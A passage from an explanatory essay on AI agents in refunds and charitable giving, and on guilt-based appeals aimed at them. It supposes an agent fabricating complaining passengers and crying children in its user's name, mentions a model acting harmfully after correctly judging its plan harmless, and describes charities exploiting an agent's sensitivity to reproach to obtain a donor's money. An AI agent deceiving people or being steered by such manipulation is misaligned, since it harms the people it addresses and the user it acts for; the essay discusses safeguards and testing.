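A personal agent could do something similar over a refund. If Mark tells it only to get his money back, it might invent other angry passengers who are complaining too, or tell the airline's employee that his children are crying. Mark asked for neither, but he still owes the employee a correction because the agent wrote in his name. He can do less than a charity to prevent this. A charity can test its agent on a thousand invented donors, while Mark only installed an app, so the company that made it has to do most of the work. The company can restrict the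 agent to Mark's own accounts, show him every message it sends, and have the agent ask him before it presses anyone who has said no. He can't rely on asking the agent whether its plan would hurt anyone, given how Mythos 5 behaved after answering that question correctly.

### When the donor has an agent too

If Ruth had an agent of her own, charities would have a reason to write appeals for it as well as for her. This has barely begun. According to Civil Society, Trussell, a British anti-poverty charity, announced in September 2026 what it called the UK's first donation made entirely through an AI agent. The payments company GoCardless built the system for a test programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. A donor can ask the assistant about the charity's work, then chooses the amount and gives her bank details to set up a direct debit. The donor still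 decides, so an appeal to guilt would have to work on her.

Anna's Archive asked visiting AI agents for money, and UK Fundraising notes that some agents already have budgets and permission to spend them. If one of these agents read "because you stopped, a child went without", what would the accusation mean?

It would mean little as an accusation against the agent. The money belongs to Ruth, and the agent has given up nothing and kept nothing for itself. The only standard it can clearly fall short of is the one she set. If she told it to give £10 a month to breakfast clubs and it missed March, the charity could fairly point that out. If she told it to stop, it did nothing wrong by stopping, however hungry the children are.

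A reproach might still change what the agent does, whether or not it feels anything. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who are told they have failed a child usually try to make amends. Models also differ in how generous they are. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in games about sharing money and found four of them consistently more generous than people. The games didn't involve guilt, but Ruth should still care whether her agent gives away her £10 because of her wishes or because of the model it runs on.

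A developer could test whether reproach affects an agent's giving by showing it the same facts about a charity with and without a reproach. If the agent gives more when the charity scolds it, the charity is getting Ruth's money through a flaw in her software. That resembles a security problem more than persuasion, and the charity would be wrong to exploit the flaw even if no human or machine felt bad.

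Anna's Archive also wanted agents to persuade people to give. That is more worrying, because Ruth has learned to distrust a charity's emails but may trust her own agent. If the agent passed on message C as its own advice, she would be less likely to notice that the charity had no evidence.

Her agent could instead check the claim and tell her, "The charity says a child missed breakfast because you stopped giving, but it hasn't shown that. £10 would buy twenty breakfasts." But it shouldn't filter out every uncomfortable message. If Ruth had promised to start giving again in January and forgotten, she would probably want to know, even if it made her feel guilty.
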